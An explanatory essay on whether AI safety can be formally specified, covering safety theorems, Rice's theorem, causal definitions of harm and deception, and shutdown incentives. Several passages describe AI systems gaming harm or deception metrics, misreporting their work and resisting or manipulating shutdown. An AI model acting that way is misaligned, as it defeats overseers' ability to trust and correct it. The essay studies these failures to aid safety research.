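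Tegmark and Omohundro hope that blocking enough routes to harm will add up to safety. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. They want a proof at every stage: for the design, for the computer chips that run the AI, for the DNA synthesis machine and for the drones. Some of the statements to be proved are easy to write down, such as that a chip runs only programs with a valid certificate. Others are not, such as that a molecule is "safe for humans", which the design program would have to prove. This is the kind of statement they had postponed.

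In *Sequent*, Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and their colleagues announce a new nonprofit for alignment research. They would ideally prove a superintelligence safe before building it, but expect to settle for much less. They plan to prove, under assumptions about training, that certain methods lead to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour as training time and data grow. They will use these theorems to decide which experiments to run, even where the assumptions don't strictly hold. They have strong AI provers, but still think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, which supports Bob's side of the dialogue.

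### "This system will not cause mass death"

This sentence seems a good candidate for a theorem, because nearly everyone agrees with it and it ignores most of what people value. But to prove it, someone has to replace its ordinary words with exact ones. Suppose that "mass" means more than a million people. Here are six attempts:

| Attempt | Ordinary things it forbids | Disasters it allows |
|---|---|---|
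| At most a million people die in any year | Everything, since about 60 million people die every year | None, since no system can meet it |
| At most a million more people die in any year than if nobody had switched the system on | Better farming that lets the population grow by a tenth, which in time adds millions of deaths a year | Sterilising everyone |
| The same, but counting deaths over all time | Anything that leads to a million more births, since everyone born eventually dies | Killing everyone now, since people who are never born never die |
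| At most a million living people die earlier than they would have without the system | Reorganising a large country's traffic, which over the years changes who has an accident and when | Locking everyone in safe cells for life |
| The expected number of extra deaths over ten years is at most a million | Making cars cheap enough for everyone, since road accidents already kill over a million people a year | A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, or a poison that takes eleven years to work |
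| Temperature, air and water stay within the range that people can survive | Furnaces and freezers, if the limits apply everywhere | A lethal virus |

"Death" causes fewer problems than the other words. "Will not" has to become a probability and a period of time, and the fifth attempt shows how either can conceal a risk. Its limit on expected deaths allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight billion people die, because that is only 800,000 expected deaths.

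A definition of "cause" has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. By that comparison, a system that kills half of humanity has reduced the number of deaths if another AI would have killed everyone. The definition also has to specify whether a death counts when a person made the final decision. Excluding such deaths would allow the system to talk a general into launching missiles, while including them would make an AI that designs a popular car responsible for its drivers' accidents.

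A safety theorem about "this system" must define what the system includes. If it includes only one program on one computer, the theorem could be true even if that program writes another program that kills people. If it includes everything that results from the program's output, it also includes the people who took the program's advice.

Someone could combine the attempts, so that a rule about births blocks sterilisation and a rule about movement blocks the cells, but each added rule would also forbid more ordinary activity. The sorting specification took several attempts too, but its writers could tell it was finished because it allowed only one output for each input. A safety specification has to allow countless acceptable futures, so no similar test shows that it rules out every disaster. A powerful AI would probably be better than its writers at finding the loopholes they had missed.

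In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a lower bar, an AI that won't kill literally everyone. A commenter on *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, a summary of research on formal guarantees for AI, similarly wanted the proof to cover "don't kill all the humans". This avoids the problem of counting, since it only requires that somebody survives. But an AI that left one person alive in a cell would satisfy it, and defining "kill" raises the same questions as defining "cause".

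The table lists only six wordings, so it doesn't prove that no wording works. A rule that forbids far too much could be acceptable for a system with a narrow job. For example, an AI that only schedules trains can do its work under a rule that bars it from medicine, farming and weapons. The difficulty is greatest for a system that is supposed to do almost anything.

### Costly, difficult or impossible

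People who use formal methods often treat writing a good specification as a matter of effort. Hillel Wayne writes in *Using formal methods* that a specification becomes more comprehensive as someone spends more time on it, though going from 95% to 99% correct takes much more work than going from 85% to 95%. If effort is the only obstacle, cheaper AI labour will eventually produce a specification of safety.

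*High impact careers in formal verification*, a post about whether verification specialists can help with AI safety, considers three possibilities. People may someday define safe AI and find a version of the definition that a computer can work with. They may define it in mathematics or philosophy but never find such a version. Or they may never define it. Formal verification helps only in the first case.

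One request to the proof oracle, an example of the second case, defines an AI as aligned if simulated versions of all living people, with infinite time to study the world it made, would agree that the AI is aligned. This is a definition of sorts, but no computer can run the simulation. A commenter also doubted that it was the right definition, since people with unlimited time still have limited memories, and an AI could build a world that merely looks good to them.

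The post acknowledges that the first two cases may differ only in the tools and effort they require, which is close to the view that specification is merely a lot of work. It adds that in practice nobody will do a task that takes ten times as much engineering. The third case is different, because no amount of effort lets people formalize something they can't put into words.

Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives a reason to take the third case seriously. In it, Dodds imagines hostile aliens who demand a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because they have verified a compiler before. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, money wouldn't help, because nobody can say exactly what a web browser is.

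In Dodds's experience, useful specifications are clean, stable and widely accepted, like those of compilers and encryption algorithms. They are also easy to reason about and describe a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Most systems lack several of these traits and instead have many partial descriptions, such as slides, manuals and tests, that contradict one another. When Dodds asks clients whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, they often say they have never thought about it.

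Those clients have to make a decision, because there is no existing answer for more work to uncover, and each decision commits them to others. PDF readers show how systems get into this state. People tend to blame the reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection that Galois studied, most files were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Wayne's percentages only make sense if there is a complete specification to approach, and PDF had none.

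Dodds acknowledges that better tools may let people specify more kinds of systems. His argument is about software, not alignment, and it concerns complete specifications, while safety may need only a partial one. He mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust programs don't misuse memory, without anyone having to specify everything else each program does. "Doesn't cause mass death" looks like the same kind of partial rule, and it could apply to every AI.

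But memory errors happen inside a computer and can be described using addresses and values that engineers had already defined. The rule lacks the clear boundary that Dodds looks for because deaths happen outside the computer. People agree on the clear cases but disagree about the cars and timetables in the table. They also disagree about the larger goal. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* calls the usual standard "quite hazy" and proposes avoiding a hostile AI takeover as a better one.

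### Leaving people out of the specification

Most attempts to specify alignment begin with human values or human welfare. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who specialises in verified systems, argued in a 2026 essay that this may be the wrong level. Life has layers, from molecules through cells and organisms to societies, and a specification could define what an AI should serve at any of them. He sees no obvious reason to choose the layer of individual people.

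His engineering reason is easier to accept than his philosophical one. To a verification engineer, people resemble an old, complicated program that nobody designed to be understood, so a specification that includes them will be complicated too. If it covers N separate concerns, the proof may have to deal with how each pair interacts, which takes roughly N² cases, or about ten thousand for a hundred concerns.

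Verification engineers sometimes avoid this by proving a theorem about a larger system. If they verify only a program written in C, the specification has to include the rules of C, which are long and intricate. If they also verify the compiler and the processor, they can state the theorem about the whole machine, for example which signals it sends in response to which inputs. The rules of C then become a step inside the proof, so nobody has to trust them. An error in those rules would either make the proof fail or leave the theorem true.

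Chlipala suggests that models of human beings could likewise appear only inside the proof. The top-level specification wouldn't mention people, and an AI would build its own models of them to achieve some simpler goal.

The comparison works for C because the customer only cared about what the machine does, which they can describe without mentioning C. People who want a safe AI do care about people, so a specification that doesn't mention people must pick a goal that happens to protect them. Someone would have to prove that it does, and the statement of that theorem would have to mention people again. Chlipala admits that people may not be clever enough to find such a specification, and he left his own example for a later essay.

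He also warns that an AI left to work out for itself what people want might learn fastest by confining everyone in simulations, or by filling their social media with provocations to see how they react. The specification would need a rule against this from the start, and writing that rule is much the same problem.

### Rice's theorem

Even a perfect definition of safety would not give people a test that works on every AI. A theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 covers properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

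Suppose someone claims to have a procedure that always decides whether a program will ever send the command "launch". The following steps show that it can't exist:

1. Take any program P and ask whether it will ever finish running.
2. Write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then sends "launch".
3. The new program sends "launch" only if P finishes.
4. Give the new program to the procedure. Its answer reveals whether P finishes.

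The procedure would therefore decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so this one can't exist. The same construction works with any other harmful output in place of "launch".

This rules out a general method for deciding whether any given AI is safe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, as they do with encryption software. It strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory, but checking every state of a real computer would take far too long to be useful.

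Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a gatekeeper that accepts a system only when it comes with a valid proof, as in the guaranteed safe AI proposals. Checking a given proof always finishes, and the gatekeeper never has to decide whether a system it rejects is dangerous.

The gatekeeper will also refuse some safe systems. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program searches for an exception and sends "launch" if it finds one. Mathematicians have checked up to enormous numbers without finding an exception, and nearly all expect that none exists, so the program is almost certainly harmless. But nobody has proved the conjecture, so the gatekeeper must refuse the program.

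Better provers would reduce this loss but not eliminate it. Suppose every program that never sends "launch" had a proof that it never does. Someone could then run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually either the program would send "launch" or the search would find the proof. This procedure would decide whether any given program ever sends "launch", which Rice's theorem rules out. So for any system of axioms that proves only true statements, some safe programs have no proof in that system.

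Programs built around unsolved conjectures are rare, and engineers can usually rewrite a program so that its safety is easier to prove. The gatekeeper's refusals are a real loss when they block systems that people want and can't rewrite, including today's large language models. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept that loss. They compare their rule to drug approval, under which a company must show regulators that a drug is safe before selling it, and want to require the makers of powerful hardware to block any program that lacks a proof.

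Drug regulators also refuse some safe products, but a company can run a trial on almost any drug and get an answer. A developer whose system is safe but can't feasibly be proved safe could search for a proof forever. If the rule applied today, no chatbot would run on that hardware, and a country that refused to join would be the only one with chatbots.

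## Can harm and deception be defined formally?

The attempts to write down "this system will not cause mass death" repeatedly had trouble with the word "cause", because judging whether something caused an outcome requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Computer scientists can make that comparison exactly with structural causal models, which researchers have used to define harm and deception, two of the things people most want to rule out in an AI.

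### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables are hidden factors set outside the model, which specifies only their probabilities. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables that directly affect it. Once the hidden factors have values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

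Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who catch it if nobody treats them. There are two treatments, and three independent hidden factors determine how a patient responds:

- Half of all patients are robust, which means they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which then does nothing for them.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which then kills them.

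The equation for recovery has three cases. An untreated patient recovers if robust. A patient on treatment 1 recovers if robust or not resistant. A patient on treatment 2 recovers if not allergic. Out of 100 typical patients, this gives:

| Patients | Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Either | No | Lives | Lives | Lives |
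| 10 | Yes | Either | Yes | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| 24 | No | No | No | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| 16 | No | Yes | No | Dies | Dies | Lives |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Dies | Dies | Dies |

Each of the last three columns shows an intervention, which replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a fixed value. For example, everyone gets treatment 2 regardless of what their doctor would have chosen.

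A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to the same patient under a different action. Suppose a patient took treatment 2 and died. Only allergic patients die on treatment 2, so this one was allergic. Being allergic has no bearing on being robust, so the chance that the patient was robust is still one half. To find the counterfactual, we keep these hidden factors fixed, replace treatment 2 with no treatment, and solve the equations again, which gives the patient a 50% chance of living. No trial can observe this directly, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it.

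### Harm as a counterfactual

Richens and colleagues start from the account of harm that they regard as the most widely accepted in philosophy: an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. To make this exact, they choose a default action for comparison, such as no treatment. The harm done by action a, in situation x and with outcome y, is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

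Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome it might have led to, and U measures how good things are for the person affected. For each y*, the formula multiplies the chance that the default would have led to y* by the amount the person would have gained, ignoring cases where they would have lost, and then adds up the results.

If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the patient who died on treatment 2 lost 1 and had a 0.5 chance of living untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Twenty patients in every hundred die on treatment 2, so the average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which matches the ten robust but allergic patients in the table. Treatment 1 has an average harm of 0, because everyone who dies on it would have died without it.

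Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average advantage over the default equals its benefit minus its harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Both treatments save 80 patients in 100, so an AI that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either one. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

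To give an AI that preference, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is a number that somebody has to choose. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. One that penalises variation in the return never takes the certain $10, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment. The harm-averse assistant takes the $10 if λ is at least about 12, and otherwise multiplies by 20.

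Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to the dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model fitted to trial data. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could remove 90% of the harm while losing only 2% of the benefit. But the calculation assumes that a patient who responds unusually well or badly at one dose would do the same at every other. A trial that gives each patient a single dose can't confirm this.

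### Objectives that ignore counterfactuals

Richens and colleagues prove that penalising certain outcomes, for instance by scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, cannot replace counterfactuals in every case. For any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the objective's best choice can be needlessly harmful. A choice is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. The result holds even if the AI retrains after the change. The theorem requires a default and two other actions, and a person who cares enough about outcomes that no action is better for them whatever happens.

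There could be a second world in which the treatments swap roles, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients instead of treatment 2. In both worlds, 50% of untreated patients survive, and 80% survive on either treatment. An objective that uses only these figures ranks the treatments the same way in both worlds, so if it picks a treatment, that treatment is the harmful one in one of the worlds. The extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 helps in the first world but makes things worse in the second.

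The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely. The proposed remedy also faces a difficulty, because a trial would give the same figures in both worlds, so the AI couldn't use it to work out which world it is in. From those figures alone, either treatment might harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues assume that the causal model is known, though they also discuss upper bounds on harm for when it isn't.

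### A default outcome instead of a default action

The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that lawmakers can't do without it, since the draft of the European Union's AI Act mentioned harm more than 25 times. In their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

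1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The obvious test of whether an action caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a broader test, developed by Joseph Halpern, that allows changing the action while holding some other variables at their actual values.

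Under the definition in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. For the same patients, the definition from Richens and colleagues gives 0% and 10%. The 16% are the patients who die on treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2, and a comparison with no treatment leaves them out. The 20% are all the patients whom treatment 2 kills, including the four in the table who would have died under any option.

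Richens and colleagues object to the first figure because Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. When one drug works less well than another for some patients, people usually call it less effective rather than harmful. The disagreement is about which baseline to use, so more data about the disease would not settle it.

### Pre-emption

Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp, which may hold either refugees or rebels who are about to massacre them. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to hold the refugees. They would have died either way, so by a simple comparison of outcomes, the drone harmed nobody.

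Halpern's test avoids this conclusion. The rebels actually killed no one, because the refugees were already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live. So the bombing caused their deaths, and since the default is that they are alive, it harmed them.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out the causal path by which the bombing prevented the massacre. But they show that the equations don't determine which paths to leave out, so someone has to choose. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The equations are the same in both stories, yet the theft seems to harm Bob, while many people would say that the shot does not.

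Beckers and colleagues complain that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired result. Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues' own rule finds harm where there seems to be none. Suppose an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The rule lets us hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire. The soldier would then have survived a rescue attempt, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the officer could not have saved him.

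### Failing to help

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it would be odd to say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues avoid that conclusion by setting Robin's default at having no clubs. If Batman had bought Robin clubs every year, the default would be different, and keeping them would count as harm. They make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one, because the default differs even though the equations are the same.

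Richens and colleagues handle these cases by choosing a default action. Someone who keeps their own golf clubs does no harm, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs a customer has already paid for does. The choice of default matters more for an AI doctor. If the default is to do nothing, the AI can withhold a cure from everyone without it counting as harm.

Each kind of default has its own counterexamples. Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action itself can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor did harm, but comparing the treatment with itself gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the treatment in this case should be compared with no treatment. They also object that measuring harm against a default level of well-being misses too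 many harms. For example, someone who steals half of a lottery prize leaves the winner rich, and so probably above any level that counts as bad.

Whether an action counts as harm can also depend on which options the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into a safety fence and Bob is slightly hurt. If the model allows only two actions, hitting the fence or doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob insists that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a third action, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right, but they consider it an advantage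 that the definition shows exactly where the two sides disagree.

### Harm spread over many people

Most safety specifications would concern populations, so they need a rule for combining the harms to individuals. *Quantifying Harm* gives reasons to doubt that the simplest rule, adding them up, is enough. Two policies may each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, but people judge them very differently if one picks its victims at random and the other picks them all from a poor minority. People also distinguish between a policy that is certain to harm one particular person and one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

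One proposal is to replace each person's probability of harm, p, with a weighted version, w(p), and add up the results. *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (2021) uses weights that raise small probabilities and lower large ones, as people seem to do when they buy lottery tickets. Beckers and colleagues reply that people sometimes ignore small probabilities instead.

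The choice of weights could matter a lot for a safety specification. Suppose a policy gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. The ordinary sum is 8,000 expected deaths. Weights that treat one in a million as zero give no harm, while weights that multiply it by ten give 80,000 deaths. All these sums, like a limit on expected deaths, also treat a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together as no worse than a separate one-in-a-million risk to each person.

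### Later criticisms and rival definitions

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found that ranking treatments by how many people they harm can lead in a circle. They invented three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, which has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs, 1/2 recover with side effects |
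| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent disease, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A hospital that started with no treatment and switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than if it had not treated them.

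The circle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison and the count treats small and large harms alike. With a single fixed default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives each action one number, so it can't produce a circle. The criticism therefore applies more to counting harmed patients than to their definition.

Sawant and Stensrud's other objection affects both. Counterfactual harm depends on how the same patient would fare under two treatments, which no trial can measure. They prefer to define a treatment as harmful if its average utility is lower than the standard treatment's, a comparison that a trial can make. By that definition treatments 1 and 2 are equally good, although one of them kills ten people who would have lived. Choosing between the definitions means deciding whether that difference matters enough to rely on a quantity that no trial can measure. The averages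 also depend heavily on the utility scale. Sawant and Stensrud show that for any ranking of the three tuberculosis options, there is a scale that produces it while preserving the order of the outcomes.

Two definitions from 2026 avoid naming a default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions by measuring what share of people would have done better with the one whose average result is worse. This measure applies to a pair of actions, so judging how harmful a single action is still requires choosing what to compare it with. *Owner-Harm* (2026), which covers AI agents that damage whoever deploys them, defines harm as leaving the owner worse off than before the agent acted, provided one of the agent's actions was a cause of the change. This is much easier to measure, but it misses some thefts. If an owner with $100 earns another $50 while the agent is working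 and the agent steals $40, the owner ends up with $110, so by this definition the agent did no harm.

### Harm in a safety proof

A theorem could use either of the 2022 definitions, since both turn a causal model and an action into a number, much as the guaranteed safe AI architecture requires. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) works towards such a guarantee for a narrow task, in which software helps an expert classify something, such as a medical scan. The software does harm only when the expert would have been right without it. The method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses.

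Broader guarantees would be harder. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, though they expect most practical models to be small. Proving that an action is harmless under their definition may require ruling out every alternative action and every set of variables that could be held fixed. Richens and colleagues point out that even their own model of drug doses doesn't fit this definition, because doses and symptoms vary continuously.

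People would also have to supply facts that no one can learn by inspecting a machine: how good each outcome is for each person, what the default is, and how the hidden factors work. A cautious specification could use an upper bound on harm instead of a model of the hidden factors. In the disease example, either treatment can harm at most 20% of patients, because only 20% die. But a gatekeeper with a limit of 5% would then refuse treatment 1, even though it harms no one.

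An AI rewarded for keeping measured harm low would have reasons to exploit these choices. If the default is a level of well-being, it could take everything people have above that level. If the weights ignore small probabilities, it could spread a risk thinly over everyone. If the default is inaction, it could make people dependent on it. Suppose a hospital leaves its prescriptions to an AI, and over ten years the doctors lose the skill to write their own. If the AI then stopped prescribing, the result would be catastrophic, so almost any prescription it wrote would compare well with inaction. Freezing the default at the doctors' original skill would avoid this, but someone would have to keep modelling the hospital as if its doctors had kept that skill.

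*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI's own internal causal model. This definition may help predict what an AI will do, but it is a poor safety standard because an AI with a mistaken model can do a great deal of harm while expecting to do none.

### Deception in a game

Deception involves at least two parties, so its definition needs a model that includes their goals. A structural causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions and others record how well each agent does. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli used such games to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if three things are true:

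1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are defined here by an agent's behaviour rather than its mental states. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case when the agent would be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did.

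Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees S's move and decides whether to attack. T gains by attacking if S is weak and by not attacking if S is strong. S scores 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

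S does best by always defending. T then learns nothing when S defends, so it assumes S is probably strong and attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by bluffing and would get 1 by retreating honestly.

When S is weak, all three conditions hold. T falsely believes that S is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. S bluffs to prevent the attack, because a weak S would retreat and score 3 points if T were certain not to attack. S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend no matter what it observed about its own strength.

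This last step depends on the wording of the third condition, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates as a requirement that the deceiver not operate as though the proposition is true. The bluff might fail that requirement, because a weak S that always defends operates exactly as a strong one does. Perfect bluffs are awkward for a definition that looks only at behaviour, because the bluffer's behaviour does not reveal the bluff.

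### True statements, silence and unused lies

The definition handles misleading true statements well because it doesn't require S to have said anything false. Suppose an AI that sells used cars tells a buyer that a car passed its inspection in March, but omits that the brakes failed in April. The buyer acts as though the brakes work and would otherwise have walked away. If the sale were certain, the AI would have been willing to mention the brake failure. It also refuses to use the car for its own deliveries, so it doesn't believe that the brakes work. The AI has therefore deceived the buyer, even though its statement was true. But a check for deception takes a specific proposition as an input, so someone has to think of asking about the brakes.

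Silence can also be deception, since saying nothing is a decision. Whether it is depends on the alternative policy. If the seller keeps quiet to make the sale and would otherwise speak up, it deceives the buyer. If it would keep quiet even when the sale was certain, perhaps because each extra message lowers its utility, it doesn't intend the sale in the required sense, so its silence is not deception, even though the buyer is just as misinformed. The alternative policy therefore has much the same role as the default in the definitions of harm.

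Taken literally, the three conditions are also too broad, because they don't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a customer wrongly thinks that a shop belongs to a local family, and would shop elsewhere if they knew the truth. The owner knows that the belief is false and cuts prices to attract the customer. The conditions hold, because the owner intentionally causes the purchase and doesn't share the customer's false belief, but the owner did nothing to mislead anyone.

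In another respect, the definitions are too narrow. Under them, a lie that doesn't change what the listener does isn't deception, because a listener who would act the same either way has no identifiable belief. An AI could falsely report what it did overnight to a supervisor who files the report unread, and this wouldn't count as deception, though anyone supervising an AI would want to know about it.

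### Systems without clear beliefs

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* sees an advantage in defining belief through behaviour, since people can test for a belief without a theory of the machine's mind, by changing the conditions and watching whether the behaviour changes. But if it doesn't, the test can't reveal what the system believes. Language models are also harder to test because they may be playing a role, or their apparent beliefs may shift with the conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behaviour. It contrasts this with a stricter view, which requires an internal structure that represents the proposition. On either view, people need to know what a model believes before they can tell strategic deception from a reflex.

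*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, also requires that a deceiver privately keep an accurate picture of the facts. It advises researchers to be careful with words like "deception" when experiments can't establish this.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps both parts of the ordinary concept of deception in its definition for language models. The model deliberately tries to mislead, and it makes a statement that it considers false. The definition is hard to apply because it is hard to find out what a model considers false.

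*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, instead counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the system, whatever the system intends or believes. This covers a chatbot that praises bad business plans because praise earned high ratings in training, and no one has to settle whether the chatbot knows that the plans are bad. But the definition also seems to cover honest mistakes that help the system. An AI that sells umbrellas and sincerely forecasts rain would be deceptive if the day turned out dry. A theorem that ruled out deception in this sense would have to show that the AI never makes a mistake that benefits it, which is far more than honesty requires.

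### Deception in a safety proof

Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of preventing deception. One removes a path from the game's graph, in this case the arrow from S's decision to T's decision, so that S can't gain by influencing T during training. The other, called shielding, checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the check fails. The check tests the three conditions in every possible setting of the game, so passing it amounts to a proof, within the model, that the policy isn't deceptive.

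Both methods made S honest in the war game. In a second game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and T bets on what it is. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Removing the arrow kept S from learning anything in this game, because S could earn points only by influencing T. Shielding produced a policy that always reports the true number. An AI that can't influence people at all can't teach or warn them either, so the method that looks only at the graph gives up a lot of usefulness for its guarantee.

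These games are tiny. The second has six combinations of hidden values to check, whereas a conversation that depends on 100 unknown yes-or-no facts would have about 10^30. Sahbane and colleagues also fixed T's policy in advance, allowed only one move each, and needed a safe policy to start from. They suggest checking a random sample of settings in larger problems, but that would no longer provide a proof.

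Applying the definition to people would require including them in the game as well. The second condition depends on what a person would have done on learning the truth. Researchers can sometimes tell some people the truth and compare their decisions with those of others, but this shows how groups behave, not what a particular person would have done. For the same reason, a trial cannot identify the patients whom treatment 2 harmed.

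An AI trained hard against this definition could pass in several ways without becoming honest. It could mislead people about propositions that no one had listed. It could use pressure, flattery or habit to get people to do what it wants whether or not they know the truth, so that they have no identifiable belief that could be false. It could also come to believe its own falsehoods. The definition's third condition clears an agent that acts as though the proposition is true, so training might favour an AI that sells used cars and sincerely believes their bad brakes are good over one that knows the brakes are bad and keeps quiet. Buyers would be no safer, and the AI would no longer have the information that questioning might have revealed.

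## Can corrigibility and power-seeking be defined formally?

A mistake in an AI's definition of harm or honesty matters less if people can switch the AI off and correct it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections. Corrigibility might be easier to specify than harm, because it concerns a few people, a machine and a switch, and doesn't require a list of everything people value. A related idea is to limit the power an AI can gain, so that people can still correct it.

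### Five conditions for accepting shutdown

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied this problem with a simple model. Programmers give an AI a goal that may be wrong, and keep a button for stopping it. The AI maximises a utility function, a score much like a reward, which has to meet five conditions:

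1. It gives the AI a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the AI no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It gives the AI no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It gives the AI a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the AI pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

The obvious approach is to score the AI on its work if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed number of points for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The AI can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the meddling takes time and reduces the value of the work to 9. Its average score then depends on the points for shutting down:

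| What the AI does | Shutting down earns 0 | Shutting down earns 10 | Shutting down earns 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Makes a press less likely | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Makes a press more likely | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

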